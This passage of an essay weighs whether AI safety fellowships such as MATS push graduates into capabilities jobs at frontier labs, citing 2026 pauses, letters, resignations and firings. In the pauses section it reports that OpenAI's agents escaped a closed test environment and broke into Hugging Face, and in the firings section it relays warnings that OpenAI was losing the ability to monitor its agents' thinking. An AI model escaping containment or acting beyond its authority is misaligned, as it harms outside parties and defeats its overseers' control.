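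Staff can also give outsiders information and expertise. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, which urges lab employees to use influence that "may disappear soon", gives examples from OpenAI. When current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities, OpenAI responded with clarifications and commitments. Jade Leung, who led governance work there, is now chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former policy researcher, founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how advanced AI might arrive. Leung and Kokotajlo both worked on governance or policy, so their careers are better evidence for sending people into those jobs than into pretraining.

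Finally, employees can later use the skills and money they gained at a lab for safety work. An engineer who donates $77,000 a year would cover one person's stipend at MATS's monthly rate, but not their housing or computing. If that donation funds a safety researcher who would not otherwise have worked in the field, the engineer breaks even at a k of 1. But safety organizations complain more about a shortage of skilled applicants than a shortage of money, and this approach works only if the engineer keeps donating.

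### Which jobs 80,000 Hours recommends

80,000 Hours holds that whether a safety-minded person does good at a frontier company depends on the team they join. It says the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies seem likely to speed up progress toward very powerful AI, and it proposes a rule of thumb against work where that is a primary effect. The rule has exceptions, but 80,000 Hours confidently recommends only a few kinds of work: technical safety research, some governance research and policy work, writing and implementing the company's own safety policies, and information security. It thinks some of these are probably among the highest-impact jobs anywhere.

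The employer's character matters more for some jobs than for others. 80,000 Hours guesses that protecting powerful models from theft is useful even at an irresponsible company, because the world is safer if the models don't leak, but that communications work there is not. Among capabilities jobs, it thinks building ever larger models speeds up AI development most. It thinks fine-tuning and building applications speed it up less, although good products attract investment that pays for the next model.

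80,000 Hours also warns that a job can change. It has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reduction roles apply for other roles instead. It advises employees to notice if their work no longer has the effect they wanted, keep friends outside the company, and avoid financial or psychological positions that would make quitting hard. It thinks the people best suited to lab jobs are less sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure. Most people probably believe this describes them, so applicants are poor judges of whether it does.

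### What the job does to the employee

The strongest objection is that a lab may influence a new employee more than the employee influences the lab. Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted warned against joining for this reason. The organization thinks a complete reversal of someone's views is unlikely, since the leading companies are at least somewhat concerned about the risks, but it expects some drift. It also notes that companies select managers and staff who believe in the company's work, so newcomers mostly hear from people who already accept the case for working there. When MATS cited its mentors' good opinion of scholars' motives, a critic pointed out that many of those mentors worked at labs or closely with them, and that a lab researcher's job depends on not believing the work is harmful.

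Pay makes it harder to leave. Labs usually give employees equity and reward them for staying, and some stay after deciding they should go. The amounts have grown since 80,000 Hours wrote its advice. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Anthropic has filed confidentially to go public, possibly as early as mid-October and at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI is preparing its own offering. An employee who argues that the company should slow down would be arguing against their own financial interest.

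Contracts can also keep people quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company or reveal that the agreements existed. It stopped after a public outcry. *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board* argues that using these agreements was so adversarial that it is hard to trust any later commitment from OpenAI. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* adds that someone who finds an important safety technique at a lab may be under a strict agreement not to take it elsewhere.

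Few employees can stop anything, either. Sam Marks of Anthropic, posting in a personal capacity in September 2026, said that more senior employees are more concerned about the dangers, and that companies keep building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. If executives share the worry but don't feel able to stop, another worried engineer several levels below them is unlikely to change the outcome.

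Conscientious staff may also make the company look better than it is. Critics have said the same about 80,000 Hours, because its reputation for wanting to do good improves the image of any lab it recommends. Safety staff can supply ideas that justify what the company wanted to do anyway. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, now regrets helping to spread the idea of "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing systems and strengthening their safeguards as problems appear. In an exchange reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Brundage said the term had given people license to be sloppy and to ship products with known flaws. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that the practice had been a massive success, and that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, people will have learned this because of iterative deployment.

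These objections support Habryka's rule from the March 2026 thread that a program should be judged by the incentives in the places its graduates go. By that standard, a program that mostly sends people to frontier labs is harmful however sincere they are when they arrive, because the incentives there influence them for years.

### OpenAI in 2023 and 2024

Staff at a frontier lab have rarely shown as much power as OpenAI's did in autumn 2023, when they overruled the board that was supposed to restrain the company. The board, which ran the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, had fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, for alleged dishonesty. Employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned and replaced the board. During the dispute he seemed willing to take the staff to Microsoft, where OpenAI's nonprofit mission would not have bound them.

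In spring 2024, several senior members of OpenAI's superalignment team resigned. The team worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. They complained of a lack of support, and OpenAI had reportedly not given the team the 20% of its computing power that it had publicly promised. OpenAI then dissolved the team, so the resignations did not win more resources for safety work at the company.

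Outsiders did learn from the departures. 80,000 Hours concluded that OpenAI was investing less in safety than many people had thought, and lists the resignations among its reasons for concern about the company. The end of the non-disparagement agreements that spring was a clearer success, though it happened because of public anger. The agreements forbade former employees to mention them, so people who had signed could hardly have campaigned against them openly.

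### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic is the best test of the argument, because safety-minded people founded it and many of its capabilities staff reportedly care about safety. In 2023 it published a responsible scaling policy, which made developing more powerful models conditional on adequate safeguards. 80,000 Hours says the policy appears to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones over the following year, so Anthropic's safety-minded staff may have influenced rivals as well as their own employer.

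In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to that month's Semafor report, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new version, Anthropic would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. About a week before the new policy took effect, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit, warning of the risks. There is no public evidence that the Anthropic departures were about the pledge.

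A defender could plausibly argue that the pledge would never have existed without safety-minded staff, and that such staff may have saved other parts of the policy. But the pledge mattered most when keeping it would be expensive. The company with perhaps the most sympathetic workforce in the industry gave it up under competitive pressure, which more staff of the same kind would not have removed.

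### The July 2026 letter and the pauses

On July 28, 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories at launch, and the statement had more than 1,300 by September. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately slow frontier AI development. They warned that automated AI research might push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

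The letter is good evidence that concern is widespread in the labs but weak evidence that staff can change what management does, because management signed it too. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed that the pace of development might need managing and that Anthropic was "glad to see broad agreement". Meta declined to comment.

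The letter also asked only for the means to slow down, without calling for a slowdown itself. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, praised its organizers for framing the request this way so that people who disagreed about the danger could all sign. Some signatories had strong reservations, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

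In an earlier letter in 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen restrictions on how it could use their AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Anthropic had already refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labeled it a supply chain risk. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. A letter like this is a harder test of staff influence, because the company loses money if it agrees.

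OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer of 2026, though pressure from their staff may not have been the cause. Nolan reports that they did so "partly in response" to the growing alarm, including the July letter. But both companies were also investigating incidents in which their models had taken unauthorized actions during security tests. In the worst of these, OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Altman said this breach forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He had given this explanation by July 30, only two days after the letter appeared, so the letter is unlikely to have caused that pause. Employees may have pressed for it privately, but the breach alone would explain it.

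The pauses were also short. OpenAI told reporters that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model.

At the end of September, OpenAI announced that it was scrapping the release of a next-generation model. According to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI safety leader quits*, it did so after researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing. This is the clearest case of lab staff changing a major decision, though OpenAI was also under other pressure to cancel. It had notified more than 100 organizations about rogue activity by its agents, had paused training of its most advanced models, and was preparing to sell shares, so another public failure would have done serious damage. The researchers found the problems by testing the model, which makes the case a good argument for placing graduates in evaluation jobs but little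 evidence of what a safety-minded engineer achieves on a pretraining team.

Even a complete two-week pause in one lab's capabilities work would cause little delay under the earlier assumption that 10,000 researchers need four years to build a dangerous system. If the lab employed a fifth of those researchers, the system would arrive about 67 hours later, which would offset the acceleration caused by about 19 extra capabilities researchers. The real pauses stopped only some of the work, and staff pressure was at best one cause of them, so the staff's share of the credit might offset the acceleration caused by two or three researchers. The labs employ far more safety-minded engineers than that. Their influence could offset the acceleration they cause only if it reached beyond one company's schedule, for example by helping governments acquire the means to slow every lab at once, as the signatories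 asked.

### Resignations and firings in autumn 2026

In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He was the kind of person that advocates of safety-minded capabilities staff have in mind. He said that neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted themselves more than their rivals. His account of Anthropic seriously challenges the claim that concerned employees make a lab safer, since in his telling their concern had become a reason to keep racing.

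Two senior employees who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Marks's comments about senior staff were also a response to Coxon. Both employees published their views under their own names weeks before a possible share sale, which suggests that Anthropic tolerates open dissent.

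Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, report that public attention to the risks surged after Coxon's post and grew further when the heads of frontier companies called for a slowdown. Coxon's post preceded those calls, but the summer's security incidents and the July letter preceded both, so nobody can say how much his resignation influenced the executives.

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI around the start of October and explained why in *The Atlantic*. He had led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. That gave him more say over safety policy than almost any graduate of a training program will have, but he still decided that the culture was broken. In three and a half years, he wrote, he never knowingly met a colleague with experience of making aircraft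 fly safely or keeping nuclear reactors from melting down, and he wanted frontier labs to run with that kind of care. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of his criticism substantial and correct. The company replied, according to Financial Express' *'Not nearly careful enough'*, that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

The same week, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The case bears on whether insiders can inform outsiders. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave researchers from METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and from Redwood Research access to its offices for six days. METR then published a detailed account of the incident. Korbak says he was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, and that the company told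 him, with no details and nothing in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying he believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

OpenAI denies this. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders said that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described, and that the company has never fired anyone for raising concerns. They also promised to announce contracts with outside safety assessors within weeks. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the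 researchers worry the dismissals have already made their former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, employees who deal with outside evaluators now have a reason to share less.

Resigning publicly may be the most useful thing a safety-minded capabilities researcher can do. By the earlier estimate, Coxon's three years of work brought dangerous AI forward by less than three hours, so if his resignation post made a slowdown even slightly more likely, it did far more good than his work did harm. But few people who leave a lab get that much attention, and each resignation may get less than the last. Robinson began his own essay by admitting that quitting to sound the alarm had become "something of a cliché".

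## Can programs select people who will stay in safety work?

Because a lab's incentives can weaken a graduate's good intentions, some critics want programs to screen applicants more carefully for intent, meaning why they want the training and what they are likely to do with it. A program can ask about motives in an application or interview, or make itself unattractive to people who mainly want a career in AI. MATS has tried both and written about each, so most of what outsiders know about screening comes from its experience.

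### The barriers MATS set up

In its 2023 reply to critics, MATS said it designed its outreach and selection to attract people who wanted to reduce global catastrophic risk from AI. It also said it deliberately made the program less attractive than comparable industry programs.

MATS advertised mainly by word of mouth, in AI safety Slack groups, on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and on two specialist job boards. Someone who had never read about the dangers of AI was unlikely to hear of it. This filter weakens as a program grows, because people who have followed the subject for years apply early and the organizers then have to look elsewhere. For the summer of 2023, MATS had already posted on Twitter and been mentioned by Rob Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety. It expected the average applicant to be somewhat weaker as a result, though few applicants had yet come through these channels.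 By January 2026 it was sponsoring The Cognitive Revolution, whose show notes advertised the fellowship to "AI builders".

The stipend was another barrier, because MATS paid much less than its median scholar could have earned at an industry internship, though more than a comparable academic salary. In the summer of 2026 it paid $15,000 for 12 weeks, about a third of Anthropic's rate. Low pay deters people who want money now, but it is much less of a deterrent to someone who sees the program as a step toward a lab salary. That person gives up at most about $31,000, and less counting free housing and meals. Low pay may also deter committed people who have children or debts.

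MATS required applicants to think seriously about difficult AI safety questions and to know the field about as well as someone who had taken AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course later run by BlueDot Impact. MATS pointed out that Redwood Research's bootcamp, MLAB, had no such requirement.

A program's image can also deter some applicants. An organizer of AI Safety Camp, which runs part-time research projects, said they liked its unprestigious name because it keeps away people looking for admiration or influence. MATS can't easily deter them this way now that a place there impresses employers.

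### What MATS asks for now

For its autumn 2026 program, MATS still listed "strong motivation to contribute to AI safety" as a primary requirement, along with evidence of technical aptitude, research potential or relevant operational experience. In its current advice to applicants, MATS says that its only goal is to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, that it wants people who are "genuinely committed" and not just seeking a general career in AI, and that applicants should already be familiar with the main accounts of how AI could cause a disaster.

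MATS has loosened its reading requirement. In its call for the summer 2025 program, it told people who had not taken the introductory course to finish it before training began. MATS (2026) described that level of knowledge as part of the ideal applicant's background and encouraged people without it to apply anyway. The same post discouraged anyone who mainly wanted "an academic credential or resume signal". But MATS had also shortened the general application so that most people could finish it in one or two hours, which makes it easier to apply on a whim.

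Applicants who get past that stage face coding tests, work tests, interviews and reference checks, depending on the mentors they want. Neel Nanda's stream, for example, has set a research task of around 12 hours. But these steps mostly measure skill, and someone hoping for a job at a lab would gladly spend 12 hours on such a task. One applicant who went through the interviews and then chose another opportunity reported that brainstorming research ideas was a major part of them.

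References could reveal more about motives, because a former supervisor may know whether an applicant has cared about AI safety for years. MATS sends referees its own form, whose questions it has not published. It also bans applicants from using AI to write their answers and watches for it, but applicants can still write insincere answers themselves.

How much applicants' motives count depends largely on the mentor. For summer 2026, one stream on AI control suited people "already interested in AI safety", and another mentor wrote that it helps to want to make interpretability useful for safety. A mentor in mathematical theory described a good fit as roughly philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill. MATS's co-director, Ryan Kidd, told the podcast that selection doesn't emphasize broad knowledge of the field, mostly because mentors don't necessarily want it. He thought this might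 be a weakness if MATS didn't then help fellows gain that knowledge.

### The November 2025 debate

The most detailed public argument about screening took place in the comments on Kidd's essay *AI safety undervalues founders*. Kidd said that MATS had raised its bar with every program for four years. Oliver Habryka replied that the median participant had obviously been getting worse, and that by the end of a program half of them "couldn't really tell you why AI might be an existential risk". Kidd disagreed based on his own experience, and pointed to rising mentor ratings and coding test scores, and to an acceptance rate that had fallen from 33% in 2022 to 4.3% in 2025. Habryka answered that the acceptance rate would fall if more people were trying to get in for the wrong reasons.

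Simon Lermen, a fellow in the summers of 2023 and 2025, called Habryka's claim "sadly somewhat true" in *Simon Lermen's Shortform*. Some of the fellows he met in 2025 seemed never to have thought about whether AI might kill everyone, but he believed that most were very concerned. In a poll he ran, a significant minority seemed to have pre-ordered Eliezer Yudkowsky's new book about that danger, which is a reasonable sign of serious interest.

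Lermen also said that people with an intense fear of extinction were the exception in both of his cohorts. MATS described its barriers while recruiting for the summer 2023 program. If his impression is right, those barriers did not fill that program with such people either, and the decline Habryka saw may be smaller than he thought.

Lermen proposed that MATS state the stakes plainly on its website, with a line such as "AI could kill literally everyone", so that people who wanted a credential for a doctoral program or a lab job would be put off early. Lermen also proposed that applicants answer basic questions without the internet or a chatbot, such as why a system trained by reinforcement learning might come to seek power, why training might give an AI strange preferences, and why people might get only one chance to align a very capable system. Lermen thought that someone who understood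 these arguments but had no technical skill would be worth more to the field than a skilled person who didn't understand them at all.

A commenter disagreed strongly with that comparison, arguing that the field lacks skilled execution because most senior researchers have more good ideas than they can carry out and alignment research now needs complicated training setups. Others were not convinced, and one said that senior researchers have always had more ideas than time. When between a third and a half of the projects in MATS's fifth program were about one kind of interpretability, this person had worried that strong engineers who couldn't judge whether the work was useful would follow their mentors into it. MATS later moved away from that concentration.

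The same critic of Lermen argued that people who don't believe in the risk can still do excellent work on reducing it, for example by building good research software. Someone replied that a person who didn't care would take the highest-paying job, which would not be building tools for alignment researchers. The critic answered that pride in one's work and curiosity are motives too. They are, but as the other person pointed out, building more powerful AI satisfies both at least as well. The argument about tools is a good reason for a safety organization to hire an indifferent engineer, whom it can supervise and pay for a particular job. It is a weaker reason for a training program to admit one, because the program has no say in what the engineer does afterwards. The commenter who made this point wrote that "selecting and cultivating motivation is by far the best steering tool we have".

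A further objection was that mentors should choose the fellows because they know what their projects need, and that MATS influences admissions mainly by choosing the mentors. Kidd described this arrangement to Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, as a "chain of trust". A committee of experts helps choose the mentors, and the mentors choose the fellows. But a mentor with three months to finish a paper has good reason to care more about a fellow's programming skill than about what the fellow will do two years later. As Kidd described the chain, nobody in it is specifically responsible for predicting whether a fellow will stay in safety work.

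The commenter who had criticized Lermen eventually agreed that it would be bad if fellows did good research at MATS and then went to work on capabilities at OpenAI. They also accepted that mentors are likely to be short-sighted about this and suggested that MATS correct for it, but they still thought Lermen's questions would be easy to game. This seems right. A closed-book test keeps applicants from using chatbots, but anyone capable of getting into MATS could learn the standard answers in a weekend. The test would usefully identify people who know nothing about the subject, but it couldn't distinguish someone who believes the arguments from someone who has memorized them.

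One mentor, replying to Habryka, preferred a different signal, eagerness to understand how intelligence works. For a recent cohort, this mentor chose fellows who seemed happy to sit and think for the whole program without feeling much pressure to produce a paper. That might also screen out careerists, since they would need a paper for their next application.

### What a screen could achieve

Suppose 1,000 equally able people apply to a program, and 100 of them would later go into capabilities work. A screen correctly rejects 60 of those 100 but also rejects 180 of the other 900. Of the 760 applicants left, 40 would go into capabilities work, so the share falls from 10% to 5.3%. Three quarters of the rejected applicants would never have joined a capabilities team.

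Whether this is a good trade depends on how many places the program has. The following estimates assume that everyone who doesn't go into capabilities goes into safety. A program with 100 places would produce about 90 safety researchers and 10 capabilities researchers without the screen, and about 95 and 5 with it. It would lose nothing by wrongly rejecting some applicants, because others just as good would take their places. But an online course with room for everyone would lose 180 safety researchers to keep out 60 capabilities researchers. That is worthwhile only if one capabilities hire does more than three times as much harm as one safety hire does good, which is far from any published guess. Strict screening therefore makes sense for a small residential fellowship but makes very little sense for an introductory course.

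For the program with 100 places, most of the screen's benefit comes from adding safety hires rather than preventing harm. If five capabilities hires cancel out one safety hire, the screen is worth 5.7 safety hires, and 4.7 of those are extra people who go into safety. The screen would still be useful to someone who thinks a few capabilities hires do hardly any damage, because a place that goes to someone who leaves the field is mostly wasted.

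On the same assumption, the advantage would disappear if the people admitted after screening were 6% less productive on average. This could easily happen, because applicants differ in ability. One commenter on Lermen's post thought MATS had plenty of room to choose committed people because it gets 100 times as many applications as it can accept. The ratio was closer to 18 for summer 2026, and mentors ranked only 188 people for about 120 offers. The same screen would remove about 45 of the 188. The remaining 143 would be enough to fill the program, but mentors would lose about a quarter of the people they wanted. A screen that rejected more than 36% of the 188 would leave places empty.

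The example also assumes that the screen's accuracy is known and fixed, and that people's plans are settled when they apply. The table changes each of these assumptions in turn.

| Screen | Future capabilities workers rejected (of 100) | Others rejected (of 900) | Applicants left | Share who go into capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 10% |
| As in the example | 60 | 180 | 760 | 5.3% |
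| Applicants learn what to say | 30 | 180 | 790 | 8.9% |
| Half of the 100 change their minds later | 40 | 180 | 780 | 7.7% |

In the third row, half of the people the screen would have caught have learned to give the right answers. The program still turns away 180 people who would have stayed, for little benefit.

The last row includes applicants who are sincere when they apply but take a capabilities job years later for the money, to join a friend's team, or because their safety grants ran out. No test of intent can identify them, so the screen rejects them only as often as it wrongly rejects other sincere applicants. It rejects 10 of the 50 who change their minds and 30 of the 50 who planned to work on capabilities all along. If most people who end up in capabilities were sincere when they applied, screening can't do much, and what happens to graduates in their first few years matters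 more.

People also change their minds toward safety. MATS sees itself as redirecting toward safety people who would have worked in AI anyway, and some of them may arrive with only a mild interest in the risks. Strict screening would turn away the people a mentor might have persuaded. Lermen was pessimistic about persuading them, because he thought that anyone who has lived through the past few years of AI without concluding that it is dangerous probably needs more than a short course.

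Rejecting an applicant doesn't keep them out of a capabilities job. A strong engineer whom MATS turns down can apply to another fellowship, including Anthropic's reinforcement learning track, or go straight to a lab. They lose only what MATS would have added to their career. If that is as little as MATS believes, screening prevents little harm, and its main benefit is freeing the place for someone more likely to stay in safety work.

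### Does anything predict who will stay?

Nobody appears to have published evidence that any admissions signal predicts whether someone stays in safety work. MATS's study of its selection process looked at mentors' evaluations and publications, but a fellow can do well on both and then join a pretraining team.

Kidd told Haimes that MATS has studied for years how selection relates to results, including placements, but that his conclusions are not as strong as he would like because it is hard to know what would have happened otherwise. He also said that MATS has never selected all its fellows in the same way, since each mentor has different needs. These differences could serve as a rough experiment. If fewer fellows go into capabilities work after training with mentors who ask about motives than with mentors in the same area who only test coding, that would be some evidence that asking helps,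 though the mentors who ask may also influence their fellows more during the program.

MATS could test the signals more directly by scoring old applications for motivation, without knowing what became of the applicants, and then checking their current jobs. Suppose it did this for the roughly 446 alumni it had at the start of 2026. If 5% of the more motivated half and 15% of the other half now worked on capabilities, the difference would be over three times its standard error and very unlikely to be chance. If the figures were 8% and 12%, the difference would be only 1.4 times its standard error, and MATS would need several more cohorts to be sure. Testing only alumni would also understate how well the signal works, because the least motivated applicants presumably never got in.

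The indirect evidence is mixed. MATS's 2024 survey covered early programs that recruited mostly from people already worried about AI, and it found a much smaller share in capabilities than the later 8:1 ratio implies. This difference would be expected if the early barriers worked, but the two figures differ in too many other ways to conclude that they did.

A commenter on Kidd's essay gave a discouraging example. Between 2018 and 2020, the commenter helped recruit for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at workshops that introduced computer scientists to AI risk. Yudkowsky co-founded the institute, which is more worried about extinction than almost any other organization. The participant the commenter most clearly influenced seemed uninterested at first, decided during their conversations to work on AI safety, and a few months later quit a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities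 at OpenAI. The commenter still guessed that the workshops did more good than harm.

Another commenter thought that people who truly understand why AI might go badly would be much less likely to take a capabilities job at OpenAI, though the chance would be "definitely far from zero". That is plausible for people who apply to MATS, but the labs already employ capabilities researchers who worry about the same risks, so understanding them is at best a partial safeguard. A program might learn more by asking applicants which jobs they would refuse, and why, than by asking them to explain the danger.

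### What a program can do after admission

A program can also try to strengthen its fellows' commitment after they arrive. In 2023 MATS required each scholar to write a research plan a month into the in-person phase. The plan had to identify a threat model (an account of how AI could cause a disaster), explain how the project would help prevent that disaster, and set deadlines. This is a better exercise than an application essay because a mentor can discuss it with the scholar and the scholar has to act on it. MATS fellows still usually submit a research plan or project proposal, but the program's public descriptions no longer mention the threat model.

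Classes have been harder to sustain. In the winter of 2023–24, according to Rocket and colleagues, MATS replaced its discussion groups on a course called Alignment 201 with discussions of AI strategy. Kidd wrote in November 2025 that MATS had repeatedly tried strategy workshops and reading groups, but that fellows were much less interested in them than in its seminars. A commenter suggested that this was inevitable while fellows were competing for extension funding, since strategy discussions took time away from their papers. If so, a reading group would work better before the program begins, or as a condition of the extension.

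The choice of mentors probably matters more than any class, because mentors decide what fellows work on, introduce them to colleagues and write their references. About 275 people applied to mentor in the summer 2026 MATS program. After some 30 advisers reviewed them, MATS accepted roughly the top 10%, rejected the bottom 40%, and decided on the rest partly by how fellows and staff had rated returning mentors and partly by whether a new mentor would cover a neglected subject. It could also consider where each mentor's former fellows now work. That would be informative for someone like Nanda, who has supervised about 60 fellows, but one bad outcome among a mentor's four fellows would not be. Lermen imagined a more drastic approach that he wasn't sure would work, in which someone as opinionated as Nate Soares, a co-author of Yudkowsky's book, might cut 80% of the mentors and shrink the program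 to 10 or 20 people.

Organizers could also ask fellows to pledge not to take capabilities jobs for a few years. MATS lists no such requirement. A voluntary pledge would cost almost nothing and might make some people hesitate, especially if the program checked in with them later. But it would have to define capabilities work, which is difficult, and that difficulty would trouble conscientious fellows more than people who never meant to keep the promise. Requiring fellows to repay their stipends if they broke the pledge would deter hardly anyone, since a $15,000 stipend is about four weeks' pay for an Anthropic fellow.

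The MATS extension offers a better opportunity to screen than the application does, because by then the mentor has worked with the fellow for 12 weeks and may know far more about their plans. The extension also accounts for around 60% of all the time fellows spend at MATS. MATS currently grants extensions based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's work. Blind review guards against favoritism, but it also prevents reviewers from considering the fellow's intentions.

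If MATS did consider intentions, fellows would have a reason to hide their interest in lab jobs. That would make it harder for MATS's research managers, who give career advice as well as research help, to advise them. MATS introduced its support staff partly so that fellows could raise problems they wouldn't take to their mentors. A fellow tempted by an offer from a pretraining team is most likely to talk it over with someone who has no say in their funding.

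## What have organizers and funders done?

Since 2023, organizers and funders have changed what programs teach, which programs grow and which jobs graduates hear about, but mostly for reasons other than keeping graduates out of capabilities work. Only 80,000 Hours, which runs a widely used job board, has publicly scaled back any of its work because critics objected to helping a lab.

### What critics asked of MATS in 2023

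In a 2023 discussion about advertising, MATS worried that its program might attract aspiring AI researchers with no particular interest in reducing AI's risks, because it is a fairly simple way to get mentoring from scientists at the big labs. MATS wrote that admitting them would be bad because the program might help them contribute to capabilities sooner, and because they might take the place of someone more committed.

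That year, a LessWrong writer argued in *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers*, which uses MATS's earlier name, that alignment has no settled methods yet, so independent researchers need to be unusually good at philosophy of science and research strategy. The writer thought MATS's seminars barely covered these subjects, and that newcomers spent too much time on machine learning courses and too little on cognitive science. The letter did not mention graduates who take capabilities jobs.

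One commenter objected that MATS aimed not only to incubate independent researchers but also to place people at organizations like Redwood Research and Anthropic. MATS replied that it already ran workshops on research strategy, gave scholars individual help with it, and was reviewing its whole curriculum. The letter writer concluded that MATS was already doing most of what the letter asked for.

MATS also said it expected some alumni to join or found safety organizations, and others to return to academia, research independently, or "potentially skill-up in industry" so they could help with alignment later. It did not say which industry jobs it meant. If they include capabilities jobs, a graduate on a pretraining team could be following the plan, and its success would depend on how many such graduates return to alignment work.

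The letter's advice might have unintentionally reduced the number of graduates joining capabilities teams, because someone who has spent a summer on philosophy of science is less useful to a pretraining team than someone who has spent it training models.

### What MATS trains people for now

MATS has since moved toward the skills labs want. In November 2025 Ryan Kidd wrote that MATS places people in safety jobs mostly as "iterators", its word for researchers good at running experiments on an existing line of work. He wrote that the share of "connectors", who come up with new approaches, seemed to have fallen. Capabilities teams would want iterators for the same reasons safety teams do.

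MATS now says its mission is to solve the field's talent shortage through "training, credentials, and community". Credentials in particular can help graduates get hired by any employer, and MATS has discouraged applicants who mainly want a credential.

Teaching subjects other than machine learning could also reduce the number of graduates who join capabilities teams. MATS now covers governance and security as well as alignment and interpretability. Someone who has spent three months on AI treaties can't easily join a pretraining team, so each place that goes to governance instead of machine learning lowers the risk without any screening for intent. But Kairos and Constellation expected about 2,000 research fellows across all fellowships in 2026 and only about 300 non-research fellows, according to 80,000 Hours. Some of the research fellows will study policy, so the gap between technical and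 non-technical training is probably smaller than the gap between research and non-research places.

The policy programs are small despite having plenty of applicants. One round of a three-month fellowship at IAPS, an AI policy institute, drew thousands of applications, but IAPS heard from only a few qualified people when it tried to hire someone to help run the program.

Kidd also wants more graduates to start organizations. In *AI safety undervalues founders* he recommends prizes for new ideas, incubators for new research agendas, and programs that support neglected approaches. New organizations would create jobs for people who might go to a lab for lack of other options. If 10 of the 50 capabilities workers in the earlier illustration left safety only because they couldn't find a job in it, two small new organizations could have hired them all. Nobody has published how many people leave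 for that reason.

MATS has also become more selective about mentors. It accepted every mentor who applied in the summer of 2022, and 27% of those who applied for the winter 2026 program.

MATS is hiring an impact analyst whose findings will inform mentor selection, admissions and decisions about how fast to grow. It expects to pay $140,000 to $185,000, less than 1% of what it directs toward research each year. The advertisement doesn't mention capabilities jobs. An analyst who estimates what each additional fellow is worth could give some fellows a negative value, but MATS would have to choose to do that and then decide whether to publish the results.

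### What 80,000 Hours expects from introductory courses

In its guide to fieldbuilding, 80,000 Hours lists several ways the work can backfire, including encouraging people to do something "with negative impact". It has seen bad outcomes but thinks they are much rarer than good ones, partly because most programs simply prompt people to think about their careers and people tend to notice when advice doesn't suit them. These are better reasons to expect few unhappy graduates than to expect few capabilities hires, because a job at a frontier lab may suit someone perfectly and still do harm.

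The guide's example suggests that the introductory courses are fairly safe. Nearly 1,000 of the more than 7,000 people BlueDot Impact has reached now work full time on AI safety. 80,000 Hours reasons that if the courses made each of them about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. It does not estimate how many capabilities careers the courses are responsible for.

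Suppose BlueDot gets the same 10% of the credit for graduates in capabilities jobs. If five capabilities hires do as much harm as one safety hire does good, about 5,000 of the other 6,000 graduates would have to work in capabilities for the courses' harm to equal their benefit. If one capabilities hire does that much harm, the number falls to about 1,000. Even that seems very unlikely for courses that teach little engineering. This conclusion assumes that safety jobs at labs do good.

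### Coefficient Giving

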